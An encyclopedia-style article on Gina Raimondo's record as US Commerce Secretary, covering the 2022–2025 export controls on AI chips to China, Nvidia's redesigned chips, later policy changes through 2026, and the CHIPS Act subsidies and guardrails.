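# Gina Raimondo as US Commerce Secretary: chip export controls on China and statements on AI

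## The Commerce Secretary's powers and the October 2022 chip controls

Gina Raimondo (born 1971) is an American politician who served as US Secretary of Commerce under President Joe Biden from 3 March 2021 to 20 January 2025. She had earlier co-founded Rhode Island's first venture capital firm, then served as the state's treasurer and, from 2015, as its governor. Under her, the Commerce Department wrote the rules that cut China off from the most advanced chips for artificial intelligence (AI), awarded subsidies for American chip factories and set up a government body to test AI models.

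Commerce had usually played a minor role in foreign policy. According to a 2026 history of Biden's China strategy from the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, Raimondo recognised early that she would need to "build up her department's muscles". Most of the department's power in this area lay in the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which writes and enforces export controls on goods with both civilian and military uses. The CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022 gave the department a programme that pays companies to build chip factories in the United States. The department also contains the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement and standards agency that later housed the US AI Safety Institute.

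### How an export control works

An export control forbids companies to send a listed product or technology abroad without a government licence. BIS keeps the list, and each entry shows which destinations require a licence. The seller applies to BIS, which shares the application with the Departments of State, Defense and Energy. How officials judge the application depends largely on the item's review policy. Under a case-by-case policy they weigh the particular sale, while a "presumption of denial" makes refusal the default.

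Critics said that BIS approved 95 percent of licence applications for China. Alan Estevez, the under secretary who ran BIS for Raimondo, put the figure closer to 67 percent in *A Conversation with Under Secretary of Commerce Alan F. Estevez* (2022), a public event at the Center for a New American Security. He added that companies rarely apply when they expect a refusal, so the approval rate understates how much the rules block.

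Export controls can also target particular buyers through the Entity List, which names foreign companies and bodies that US officials believe, based on specific evidence, act against American security or foreign policy interests. Suppliers need a licence to sell them controlled items. Commerce decides who is listed jointly with State, Defense, Energy and sometimes the Treasury, through a committee that it chairs. The committee adds names by majority vote but can remove them only unanimously. Estevez disliked the word "blacklist" because BIS can still license sales of less advanced tools to listed companies.

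Neither device is much use if the goods never pass through the United States. When the first Trump administration put the Chinese telecoms company Huawei on the Entity List in 2019, suppliers replied that their goods were not US exports, as Noah Berman and Eliot Chen recount in The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025). In 2020 the administration turned to an obscure provision, the foreign direct product rule, which extends US jurisdiction to goods that foreign factories make with American technology. For example, a Chinese company might design an AI chip and order it from TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer. The chip never enters the United States, but TSMC needs a US licence to deliver it because its factory uses American machines.

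### Why a few kinds of chip matter

Developers train a large AI model by spreading the calculation over many processors that work in parallel and constantly exchange results. AI chips such as Nvidia's A100 and H100 therefore have to calculate quickly and pass data quickly to other chips. Very few companies design chips that do both. *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, an October 2022 analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), cites an estimate that Nvidia made 95 percent of AI chip sales in China. Nvidia dominated partly because of CUDA, its software for programming the chips. Customers who leave Nvidia have to re-solve many programming problems that CUDA already solves for free.

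The supply chain was also concentrated further upstream. Three companies headquartered in the United States led the market for chip design software, and every advanced chip factory depended on some American equipment. A government that controlled these few points could hold back a rival's whole AI industry and hinder its attempts to build substitutes.

### The rule of 7 October 2022

In August 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wrote to Nvidia to impose a licence requirement on the A100 and H100. BIS issued the full policy on 7 October in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022).

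The first part of the October 2022 controls put advanced AI chips, and computers that contain them, on the control list for China. It covered chips that exceeded thresholds for both calculating speed and the speed of their links to other chips, which left out processors for video game consoles. BIS would review most licence applications with a presumption of denial. It also applied the foreign direct product rule, which barred TSMC from making such chips for Chinese designers. The restrictions covered commercial as well as military buyers. The United States had barred sales of Intel's best processors to Chinese military supercomputer centres since 2015, but CSIS notes that one of them, the National University of Defense Technology, kept building leading machines with Intel chips obtained through shell companies.

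BIS also restricted items based on their use in supercomputers, which it defined as systems with a theoretical capacity of at least 100 petaflops at 64-bit precision, or 200 at 32-bit, within 41,600 cubic feet. A petaflop is a thousand trillion calculations a second. Anyone who knows that a covered item will go into a supercomputer in China needs a licence, and no exceptions apply. BIS also widened the range of foreign-made goods that suppliers need a licence to send to 28 Chinese organisations already on the Entity List, including national supercomputing centres and the AI companies SenseTime and Megvii.

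The controls on chipmaking equipment reached further into ordinary industry. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), the press release of the same day, lists the factories concerned:

- those making logic chips, which do the calculating, with three-dimensional transistors at 16 or 14 nanometres or below;
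- those making DRAM, a computer's working memory, at 18 nanometres or less;
- those making NAND flash, its long-term storage, with 128 layers or more.

BIS would presumptively deny licences for Chinese-owned factories and judge those for foreign multinationals' factories case by case. It also required licences for parts going to Chinese companies that wanted to build their own chipmaking machines. Estevez stressed that China could go on making older chips, at 28 nanometres and above, for products such as washing machines. But the limits also affected existing production. SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, had reached mass production at 14 nanometres only that year, eight years after Intel, and the rule denied that production line American equipment, including older models.

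The last part of the controls restricted what people could do. Earlier law required "US persons" (citizens and green card holders) to get a licence when they knew that their work served a weapons programme. BIS argued that China's policy of "military-civil fusion", which ties civilian companies to the armed forces, had made this hard to know. From 12 October they needed a licence to support the making of advanced chips in China even if they could not tell how the chips would be used. An American engineer, for example, could no longer calibrate a machine on an advanced Chinese production line without one. Ambrose (2022), in *New Semiconductor Export Controls Coming Into Focus*, reported that the October controls forced companies to suspend some activities in China at once. Estevez conceded that the provision had surprised many people. He said he had not meant "to go after the billing clerk",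 but had no figure for how many people would lose their jobs.

### The military purpose and the larger lead

In the rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security gave military reasons for the controls. It wrote that China was using advanced computing to design nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles, speed up military decisions and run autonomous weapons, as well as to track its own citizens. Estevez insisted that the policy was "purely about national security". When Jon Bateman of the Carnegie Endowment asked him whether the damage to China's economy might exceed the damage to its army, he conceded that this could be a consideration but said that security would override it.

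Three weeks before the rule, Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, described a broader aim in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2022). He said the United States had previously followed a "sliding scale" under which it needed to stay only a couple of generations ahead. For foundational technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips, he said this was no longer enough and "we must maintain as large of a lead as possible." As the Carnegie Endowment reconstructs the reasoning, a rival could soon join enough older chips together to match the computing power of new ones, so a fixed gap of two generations would protect very little.

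Sullivan's aim does not depend on any particular weapon, and sceptics have since doubted the military rationale. Dean Ball, a lead writer of the second Trump administration's AI plan, told The Wire China in 2025 that it was "a nice lie people in DC have told themselves" and that the controls were about economic competition. The rule's design partly supports both readings. Officials spared consumer chips and older factories, which they had no reason to do if they wanted to damage the Chinese economy in general. But they also closed the market to every commercial AI developer in China, saying they could not separate those developers from the army. Sheehan (2022), in *Biden's Unprecedented Semiconductor Bet*, judged that the rules largely deprived China of the computing power it needed to train AI at scale, and this applies to AI for translation apps as much as AI for missiles.

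### Who made the policy

The idea for the controls came mostly from outside Commerce. Before Biden took office, researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology had argued for controls on chips and chipmaking tools. Several of them joined the White House in 2021, including Tarun Chhabra, who became senior director for technology on the National Security Council (NSC), the president's foreign policy staff. Former officials described Chhabra to The Wire China as a key architect who got the departments to agree, with Sullivan's backing. Biden told his team to "go for the jugular" in economic and technological competition with China generally, but to "use a scalpel" on the controls.

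The NSC staff had a first plan by late 2021, but it took most of another year to become a rule because the departments disagreed about how far to go. Treasury officials expected China to catch up whatever Washington did. They preferred to keep Chinese companies dependent on American technology, which would give the United States leverage in later negotiations, and feared that a ban would push Beijing to build its own industry. Chhabra's side answered that Beijing was already trying to replace American suppliers. They also assumed that AI capability grew exponentially with computing power, so a small early restriction would have large effects later. Biden sided with the NSC. One official told the Carnegie Endowment that China's military exercises around Taiwan in August 2022, after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi's visit, then "enabled us to pull the trigger".

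Estevez and Thea Rozman Kendler, the assistant secretary for export administration, carried the policy through at BIS and defended it in public. The 7 October press release quotes both of them and Matthew Axelrod, the head of enforcement, but has no statement from Raimondo.

Raimondo's own role is harder to establish. The Carnegie Endowment places Commerce among the economically minded departments and reports that she shared the Treasury's "more liberal view" of export controls, but it gives no example of what she argued for. Estevez has described a milder version of that view, one compatible with supporting the controls. In a 2026 interview, The Wire China's *Alan Estevez on Why Export Controls Work*, he said that she believed, as he did, that "there's a time limit on how good these controls are going to be".

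Her choice of Estevez suggests that she disagreed with the Treasury's position. He had spent more than three decades in government, much of it buying weapons for the Pentagon, and he said in October 2022 that she recruited him partly because he looked at the job "from a national security perspective". He also said she was among the officials then telephoning allied governments. There is little other evidence of her role. Neither the Carnegie history nor Berman and Chen's reporting, for which they interviewed more than two dozen officials, credits her with a specific decision on the October rule, such as its thresholds, its limits on US persons or its date. She was responsible for the rule as head of the department that issued it, but the evidence does not show that she devised it.

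### Her explanation at MIT

Raimondo gave her fullest public account of the policy that autumn in *Remarks by U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo*, a speech at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on 30 November 2022. She argued that American export controls had for too long been "reactive", because they came only after China had obtained American intellectual property. She called the new controls "strategic, targeted, and designed to protect our national security". She said that they limited China's ability to buy or make the chips "used to train large-scale artificial intelligence models", which also power its military and surveillance systems. Ambrose (2022) noted in *Raimondo Spells Out Biden's Strategy for Competing with China* that she repeated Sullivan's phrase about the largest possible lead. She applied it to biotechnology and clean energy as well as computing, as Sullivan's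 speech had suggested.

She also rejected "decoupling", the full separation of the two economies, partly because trade between the countries exceeded $750 billion a year and exports to China supported 750,000 American jobs. Her department had just launched a scheme to help small companies sell personal care products abroad. Her wording was firmer in the speech as delivered than in the prepared text. The Sun Daily's *Competing with China not easy, says US commerce secretary* quotes her as not seeking decoupling "in any way", but saying "we're not going to allow that" of cutting-edge technology that China wanted for its military.

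These positions are compatible as long as the forbidden part of trade stays small, which was the point of Sullivan's phrase "small yard, high fence". Raimondo gave no test for how much trade could be restricted. She did warn business leaders that the policies "cannot be static", which offered little reassurance to a company planning a factory in China. A cabinet secretary's speech is also poor evidence of her private views, and this one does not show how hard she had pressed for looser rules inside the government.

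### Acting before the allies

In the text of her MIT remarks, Raimondo says of the competition with China that "we cannot go at it alone," and she commits the government to adopting measures jointly with other countries. The October rule had come out less than eight weeks earlier, and no ally had yet matched it. The US government had spent months asking the Netherlands, home of the toolmaker ASML, and Japan, home of Tokyo Electron, to restrict their companies. Both were reluctant, and the White House went ahead without them.

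The objection is that if only American companies stop selling, Chinese factories can buy from ASML and Tokyo Electron instead, and the United States loses revenue with little effect on China. The American toolmakers Applied Materials, KLA and Lam Research complained that the restrictions were stifling their ability to compete with foreign rivals. Estevez accepted the principle, telling the CNAS audience that if he stopped an American firm from shipping something that anyone could buy elsewhere, "I'm really not doing anything."

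He replied that only American companies made the eleven or so machines BIS had listed. Foreign rivals might develop equivalents in time, he said, but he expected a joint agreement before they did. He added that allies had asked to see that the United States had "skin in the game", and he called the rule a down payment.

The host that day, Martijn Rasser, defended the timing at greater length with Kevin Wolf in *The Right Time For Chip Export Controls* (2022). They granted that the policy had flaws but held that the administration had got its scope, scale and, critically, its timing right. In the copy that CNAS published, they framed the choice as a trade-off between acting alone at once and spending longer to bring allies on board, and raised the possibility that Washington had squandered future leverage. Other evidence from the period favours acting quickly. Nvidia was about to begin full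 production of the H100, and officials wanted the rule in place before Chinese companies could acquire it. Chinese chipmakers, expecting controls, were already buying equipment far beyond their needs, and each month of negotiation would have given them more time to stockpile.

Sullivan met his Dutch and Japanese counterparts at Blair House in Washington in January 2023, and by the end of the month both countries had agreed to impose controls. Their agreement came less than four months after the American controls, well within the time a competitor would need to develop a new chipmaking machine. But the agreement was only in principle. The three governments still disagreed about which companies and tools to cover and whether their engineers could service machines already in China, and the American rules were stricter on each point.

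Raimondo's role grew once her Dutch and Japanese counterparts took over their side of the talks. A person familiar with the negotiations told The Wire China that she was "very willing to pressure them, threaten them". The allies later tightened their controls, though by less than Washington wanted. Estevez maintains that the result came "close to parity". When asked about servicing in 2026, he told The Wire China that the controls covered major repairs, which mattered more to him than routine maintenance, which Chinese engineers could do themselves.

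## Nvidia's redesigned chips and the tighter rules of 2023 to 2025

The October 2022 rule stopped Nvidia from selling its A100 and H100 AI chips in China, so the company developed fast substitutes it could legally sell there. It was offering the A800 by November 2022 and added the H800 in spring 2023. Both calculated as fast as the originals. The main difference was that they passed data to other chips more slowly.

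### Why slower links were enough

Under the 2022 rule, a chip needed a licence only if it met both parts of the performance threshold, which Raimondo later called the "cut line". The Bureau of Industry and Security defined the two parts as a data transfer rate of at least 600 gigabytes a second between the chip and other chips, and a processing score of at least 4,800. The score is the chip's operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. For example, a chip that performs 600 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers scores 4,800.

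By Nvidia's specifications, the A100 performs 624 trillion 8-bit operations a second, for a score of 4,992, and its links run at exactly 600 gigabytes a second. The A800 has the same score, but its links run at 400 gigabytes a second, so it needed no licence. The H800 scores about 15,800, more than three times the limit, but it needed no licence either because its links were also below the speed threshold.

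Slower links between chips make large models harder to train, but less so than the 2022 rule's drafters had assumed. In 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security wrote that some chips outside the rule's limits offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability".

### A phone launched during her visit

Raimondo travelled to Beijing and Shanghai from 27 to 30 August 2023, partly to reopen regular contact between the two commerce ministries. The two sides agreed to exchange information on how the United States enforces export controls. On 29 August, during the visit, Huawei put the Mate 60 Pro on sale. Analysts who took the phone apart found a 7-nanometre processor made by SMIC. The October 2022 equipment controls were meant to stop Chinese factories from making chips that advanced. Chinese internet users circulated mock advertisements with Raimondo as the phone's ambassador.

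In September she told a House committee that the launch had upset her but the government had no evidence that China could make such chips at scale. The distinction was fair, since a factory can produce a few working chips at a cost no ordinary business could bear. CSIS's *Updated October 7 Semiconductor Export Controls* also treated the question of scale as open that autumn. The phone still increased the pressure on her department, which was already revising the 2022 rule.

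### The rule of 17 October 2023

The day before BIS released the revision, a senior official told reporters that it was "really focused" on closing loopholes, according to Export Compliance Daily. BIS dropped the link test. A data centre chip now needed a licence if its score, now called total processing performance, reached 4,800, and BIS would normally refuse the licence for China. Dropping the link test was enough on its own to bring the A800 and the H800 under the rules.

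BIS also added a second measure, performance density, to stop Chinese companies from buying many small chips, each scoring below 4,800, and combining them. Performance density is the processing score divided by the area, in square millimetres, of the chip's advanced logic circuits. A data centre chip with a score of at least 1,600 now needed a licence if its density reached 5.92. Nvidia's small L4 chip, for example, scores only about 1,940, but its area is 294 square millimetres, so its density is 6.6, above the threshold.

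Exporters could send somewhat weaker data centre chips to China if they notified BIS 25 days ahead and it did not object. This lighter requirement covered chips with either of two combinations:

- a score from 2,400 up to 4,800 and a density from 1.6 up to 5.92;
- a score of at least 1,600 and a density from 3.2 up to 5.92.

Chips for gaming and other uses outside data centres were exempt if their score was below 4,800, and needed only the notification if it was higher. CSET, the Georgetown research centre, gives Nvidia's RTX 4090 gaming card as an example of one that needed notification.

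Nvidia then designed the H20, a version of the H100 with most of its computing power removed, to stay below all of these limits. It performs 296 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gives it a score of 2,368, 32 points below the limit of 2,400. Dividing that score by the roughly 814 square millimetres of the H100's silicon gives a density of 2.9, below the limit of 3.2.

| Chip | Processing score | Links (gigabytes a second) | Performance density | Licence for China under 2022 rule | Licence for China under 2023 rule |
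|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 6.0 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 6.0 | No | Yes |
| H100 | about 15,800 | 900 | 19.4 | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | about 15,800 | 400 | 19.4 | No | Yes |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 2.9 | No | No |

The density measure helped Nvidia with the H20. CSET reports that Kendler of BIS told a briefing in November 2023 that the entire area of a logic chip counts. A company could therefore lower a large chip's density by leaving much of it idle. Because BIS no longer limited the speed of links between chips, Nvidia could also make the H20's links as fast as the H100's. Nvidia's two other new chips for China came almost as close to the limits. The L20 had a performance density of about 3.1, and the L2 had a performance score of about 1,540.

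The H20 was still a much weaker chip for training, with 15 percent of the H100's processing score. It was better suited to running a finished model, which often depends more on how quickly memory can supply data. The H20's memory could supply 4 terabytes a second, compared with 3.35 for the standard H100. None of the 2022 or 2023 limits applied to memory speed.

BIS also extended the chip controls to 43 more countries, to make it harder for Chinese buyers to route purchases through third parties. Companies with headquarters in China now needed a licence wherever they took delivery. But as CSET pointed out, they could still rent time on the same chips from a foreign cloud company. BIS asked for comments on this gap. In January 2024 the department proposed a rule requiring American cloud companies to verify their foreign customers, but it did not finish the rule before Raimondo left.

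Raimondo said in October 2023 that controlling computing power would "significantly slow" China's development of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the time. She added that the vast majority of chips would remain unrestricted. Both statements fit the text of the rule, although the first was a forecast. China's government protested that Washington was turning trade and technology into political weapons. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip companies, objected that broad unilateral controls could harm the American industry without improving security. BIS wrote in the rule that it shared the concern about putting American companies at a disadvantage, but it put security first.

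### "The very next day"

On 2 December 2023 Raimondo told defence officials, lawmakers and executives at the Reagan National Defense Forum in California, "We cannot let China get these chips. Period" (Martin, 2023, *'We cannot let China get these chips'*). She acknowledged that some chief executives in the room had been "a little cranky" with her over lost sales, and told them that national security mattered more than short-term revenue. She then singled out Nvidia, saying that if a company redesigned a chip around a cut line in a way that let China do AI, "I'm going to control it the very next day."

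Much of the speech was an appeal for money. Breaking Defense's *‘Game on’* reports that she called supercomputing and AI chips in the wrong hands "as deadly as any weapon that we could provide", and argued that the country had to be serious about enforcement. She said BIS had a budget of $200 million, the price of a few fighter jets and the same as a decade earlier. Her figure was about right, since Congress had given BIS $191 million for 2023, but in cash terms the budget had grown from roughly $100 million a year in the early 2010s. Her complaint was still reasonable, because the work had grown much faster than the money. BIS now had to police a class of chips across dozens of countries as well as a list of named companies. She called the older company-by-company approach "whack-a-mole", since China could replace a listed firm with a new one. She also said it was "not okay" for Japanese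 and German suppliers to sell China parts for the most advanced chipmaking machines while the United States held back its own technology.

Nvidia replied that it was in contact with the government and following its clear guidelines to offer compliant products worldwide. Raimondo soon softened the message. She told Reuters on 11 December that Nvidia could and should sell AI chips to China, except the most powerful ones, because most had commercial uses.

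Raimondo did not carry out the threat against the H20. Nvidia had already designed the chip when she spoke, and began selling it in China in 2024. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that year that Nvidia would sell more than a million H20s, worth about $12 billion. When Raimondo left office on 20 January 2025, an ordinary Chinese buyer could get one without a licence from BIS. The Trump administration imposed a licence requirement in April 2025, about sixteen months after her warning. The A800 had been on the market for about eleven months before BIS acted against it.

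Raimondo's department could have controlled the H20 almost immediately, so slow rulemaking does not explain the delay. BIS can require a licence at once by writing to a company, as it did with Nvidia in August 2022. The October 2022 rule also let BIS give such notice orally, with written confirmation within two working days, when it saw an unacceptable risk that goods would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. The April 2025 letter to Nvidia cited the same risk.

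On a more charitable reading, officials may have judged that the H20 had too little processing power to let China train frontier models, and Raimondo had threatened to control a chip that "enables them to do AI". Her remarks to Reuters support this. But the audience in California heard a promise to control immediately any chip designed around the limits, as the H20 plainly was. Her department also planned to revise the limits only about once a year, which gave Nvidia plenty of time to sell its next design.

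### Memory, machines and the charge of loopholes

On 2 December 2024, BIS extended its controls to parts that China needed to make its own AI chips. The most important was high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacked memory that feeds data to an AI chip fast enough to keep it from sitting idle. BIS restricted stacks that deliver more than 2 gigabytes a second for each square millimetre, which covered every type then in production. It also controlled 24 more kinds of chipmaking equipment and three kinds of software, and added 140 names to the Entity List. Raimondo called these the strongest controls the United States had ever imposed on China's ability to make advanced chips for its military.

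The export controls on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) did not cover Nvidia's H20, although the chip contains HBM. BIS exempted memory already packaged with a processor if the combined product mainly does processing. Chinese companies could therefore still buy this kind of memory inside Nvidia's chip, though they could no longer buy it separately for their own AI chips.

John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House select committee on China, said the rule contained loopholes and showed the influence of industry. There was evidence of loopholes. BIS left CXMT, China's leading maker of working memory, off the Entity List, even though it was trying to develop HBM. BIS also exempted Japan and the Netherlands from the new controls on foreign-made equipment, after months of negotiation with both. The delay also gave Chinese companies time to stockpile, and Reuters had reported in August that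 Huawei and Baidu were doing so with memory from Samsung.

Industry influence is harder to judge. The Bureau of Industry and Security was open about consulting companies. In the 2023 rule, it said that it had "engaged extensively" with its technical advisory committees, which include industry experts, to revise the chip thresholds. It argued that such advice reduces unintended consequences, and noted that it had acted quickly in 2022 although industry wanted more time. This answers a general complaint about consultation but does not explain particular omissions such as CXMT. Because the department needs companies' technical knowledge to write the thresholds, it will always be open to the suspicion that they helped to choose them.

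### The AI Diffusion Rule

BIS issued its widest chip control, the AI Diffusion Rule, in January 2025, a week before Biden's term ended. Earlier rules had tried to keep chips from reaching China, either directly or through other countries. This one set terms for almost the whole world, dividing countries into three groups. Eighteen close allies and partners could buy freely, countries under American arms embargoes, including China, were still barred from buying, and most others faced a cap on their purchases.

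BIS measured the ceiling with the same processing score it used for single chips. Companies could ship a total of 790 million points to each country in the middle group through 2027. An H100 scores about 15,800 points, so the ceiling was equivalent to roughly 50,000 H100s. Orders of up to 26.9 million points a year, or about 1,700 H100s, did not count towards the ceiling, and trusted data centre companies could apply for larger allowances. The rule also required licences to export the weights (the learned numerical settings) of the most heavily trained closed AI models.

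Nvidia attacked the rule as government control of ordinary computing worldwide. Supporters answered that without it, China could obtain or use chips through countries that had no controls of their own. The Trump administration announced the rule's withdrawal on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, so it was never tested. The administration said the rule would burden American companies and offend dozens of friendly governments by giving them second-class status.

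### Chip sales to China since 2025

The Trump administration first went further than Raimondo and then reversed course. In April 2025 it imposed a licence requirement that stopped H20 sales to China and led Nvidia to write off $4.5 billion. In July it told Nvidia that it would grant licences, and in August President Trump announced that the government would take 15 percent of the revenue from those sales. Beijing then discouraged Chinese companies from buying the chips.

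In December 2025 Trump agreed to sales of the H200, which has more and faster memory than the H100 and the same processing score, more than three times the limit Raimondo's department had set. In January 2026 a BIS rule replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a processing score below 21,000 and memory speed under a set limit. AMD's competing MI325X narrowly qualifies. According to Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia’s H200* (2026), the conditions included independent testing in the United States and a requirement that Chinese buyers screen their customers. Washington Examiner's *White House approves Nvidia chip sales to China despite bipartisan concerns* reports that sales to China could not exceed half the volume sold in the United States, and that the US government would take up to 25 percent of the revenue.

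The House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42 to 2 that month for a bill that would let Congress block such exports (Axios, *Bill to curb chip sales to China advances out of committee*, 2026). In July Jeffrey Kessler, who now ran BIS, told the committee that there had been "minimal exports" of H200s (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). China was also restricting imports of the chips, and in August it let in limited deliveries under its own licences (James, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, 2026).

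On 16 November 2026 BIS imposed rules on the rental of chips abroad, the gap in its controls that it had asked about in 2023. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) reports that overseas data centres serving companies from China and other embargoed countries must now identify who uses their chips. Sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil need additional licences because buyers there might pass chips on. The rule took effect immediately, but *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) notes that companies with sales under way have 90 days to obtain the licences. The rule followed an uproar over Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Commerce had begun investigating Megaspeed in 2024, Raimondo's last full year in office.

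Three days later the committee's Republican chairman, Brian Mast, published licensing records that the government normally keeps confidential. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) reports that companies had asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China and that BIS had approved more than 879,000. AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026) reports that the approvals ran from December 2025 through May 2026 and included 150,000 chips for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, both of which are on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies.

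Chris McGuire, a former US official, called it "astonishing" that over 30 percent of the AI chips sent to China had gone to companies on that list. That percentage matches the companies' share of approvals, not deliveries. Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and the carmaker BYD account for 272,000 of the 879,000 chips approved, and the entries are marked "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). Several large Chinese internet companies have each received about 10,000 H200s, according to people who spoke to Reuters, and Nvidia says it has since stopped shipping them to China. Commerce defends the approvals, saying they followed a published rule with added security conditions.

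## The CHIPS and Science Act and her argument for outpacing China

The CHIPS and Science Act was meant to increase US capacity to make chips, while export controls limit what China can buy. Asia Times puts the Act's total funding at $52.7 billion, including $39 billion for factories and $11 billion for research. Companies could also claim a tax credit worth a quarter of what they spent on a chip factory.

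Raimondo lobbied Congress for the law and then ran its main programme. In McKinsey's *Gina Raimondo on bolstering US competitiveness*, an interview after she left office, she called herself "the architect of the CHIPS Act". That description fits her role in the programme better than her role in the law, because Congress had written the framework for the subsidies into a defence act for 2021, before she took office. The 2022 law amended that framework and funded it. She helped negotiate the 2022 bill, including the dispute over whether a company could take both a grant and the tax credit. Rhode Island PBS's *Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Offers a Parting Shot at Trump* credits her with helping to win support from both parties.

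### Targets and bargaining

In *The CHIPS Act and a Long-term Vision for America's Technological Leadership*, a speech at Georgetown University in February 2023, Raimondo described how chipmaking had moved abroad. The American share of world chipmaking capacity had fallen from 37 percent in 1990 to 12 percent. The United States made none of the most advanced chips, while Taiwan made 92 percent of them. Her goals for 2030 were at least two large new clusters of factories for leading-edge logic chips, several plants for advanced packaging (which joins finished chips into one unit), and memory chips made at a competitive cost. She said she was not aiming for self-sufficiency.

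A year later, Raimondo raised the target. In *Investing in Leading-Edge Technology*, a February 2024 speech at CSIS, she predicted that the United States would make about 20 percent of the world's leading-edge logic chips by 2030, up from zero. She linked this to AI, saying that training one frontier model took tens of thousands of such chips, and that American companies designed them but made none at home.

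By then Commerce had received more than 600 statements of interest. It planned to spend about $28 billion on leading-edge factories, but companies had asked for more than $70 billion to build them. Raimondo said she told each chief executive "you'll be lucky if you get half of that", and they ended up with less than half. She gave priority to projects that would be running by 2030 and turned down good proposals with later dates. When the host asked whether the money was enough, she said it was enough for the 20 percent target, but that the country might later need a second CHIPS Act, according to the transcript, CSIS's *Secretary Raimondo* (2024).

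Raimondo hired a couple of hundred people for the programme, recruiting on Wall Street and in Silicon Valley. Some in Congress asked why she had not hired more policy analysts. She recalled her answer in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Task Force Report* (2025), the transcript of a public event: "I have an investment job." Her department paid each award in instalments, a small amount first and more as the company met milestones. This mattered most for Intel, which won nearly $8 billion while it was struggling to catch up with foreign rivals and removed its chief executive in December 2024. She said the payments would stop if Intel did not do what it had promised.

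It is harder to tell how much investment the subsidies caused. Companies had announced almost $200 billion of chip factories before the department announced any award. Raimondo counted this as an early success, and many of the companies were surely expecting grants or the tax credit, but some would have built anyway. She later said that each public dollar had come with ten private ones, the ratio she had set as a goal at Georgetown. But that ratio counts all the private money in a project, including money the company would have spent without a grant.

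### The guardrails

The subsidies would have undercut the export controls if companies could take them and spend their own money on factories in China, so Congress attached conditions, known as guardrails. On 19 September 2023, Raimondo promised a House committee that her department would pay out no money until it had finished the detailed rules, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis (2023). The department published them six days later in NIST's *Preventing the Improper Use of CHIPS Act Funding* (2023). In early December she was still hoping to announce the first award.

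For ten years from the date of the award, the main guardrail limits how far a recipient may expand chip manufacturing in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. The limits are looser for older "legacy" chips.

| Factory in China | What a recipient may do over ten years |
|---|---|
| Existing, advanced chips | Expand capacity by up to 5 percent |
| Existing, legacy chips | Expand capacity by up to 10 percent |
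| New, advanced chips | Nothing |
| New, legacy chips | Build only if the output mainly serves the Chinese market |

For example, if a company's agreement records that its advanced factory in China can process 100,000 wafers (the silicon discs that chips are cut from) a year, the company may add space or production lines to reach 105,000. NIST's *Frequently Asked Questions* says this allowance covers the whole decade, not each year. Extra output from routine equipment upgrades in the existing building does not count against it.

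The guardrails and the export controls use nearly the same thresholds to separate old chips from advanced ones. The guardrails' limits for memory chips match those in the October 2022 equipment controls. Their limits are somewhat stricter for logic chips, since only designs at 28 nanometres or older count as legacy.

A second guardrail bars recipients from joint research or technology licensing on sensitive subjects with a "foreign entity of concern". The term covers everyone on the Entity List and any company based in China. The department exempted routine business such as work on international standards, patent licences and customer support. It refused to exempt toolmakers' joint work with suppliers of chemicals and materials, because this could help China make advanced chips. A company that breaks the research ban must repay its whole award. The secretary can demand full repayment for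 a forbidden expansion, or instead accept an agreement that reduces the risk.

The guardrails therefore restrict some decisions that export controls do not, such as where a company builds its next factory. NIST also warns that the research ban may be stricter than a BIS licence, so a company could have permission to export a technology and still lose its subsidy for sharing it. But the guardrails apply only to companies that signed an award, and the limit on expansion does not cover factories that make chipmaking machines or materials.

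Raimondo often described the whole programme in terms of security. "This is fundamentally a national security initiative," she said at Georgetown, according to The Hoya, the university's newspaper. She used almost the same words when the department released the guardrails and again at the Reagan forum that December. She relied on the security argument most when explaining why good companies would get no funding. The description is fair but incomplete, because at Georgetown she also asked the industry to help bring a million more women into construction and called on universities to triple their graduates in chip-related fields.

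### "A fool's errand"

In December 2024, four weeks before she left office, Raimondo told the Wall Street Journal that the CHIPS Act "matters more than export controls." She said that "trying to hold China back is a fool's errand," called the controls "speed bumps," and said the way to win was to "run faster" (Ward and Fitch, *Raimondo: U.S. Needs to Invest to Win Chip Race*, 2024; online as *Raimondo Says Holding Back China in Chips Race Is a 'Fool's Errand'*).

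A year earlier, at the Reagan forum, she had said, "No way are we gonna let them catch up," and promised to deny China "our most cutting edge technology", as Breaking Defense reported. In March 2024 she still said that the United States would "do whatever it takes" to keep advanced chips from China, according to *U.S. will 'do whatever it takes' to curb China's access* (Calonzo and Heijmans, 2024). Asia Times therefore presented the interview as a change of mind by the official who had led the effort.

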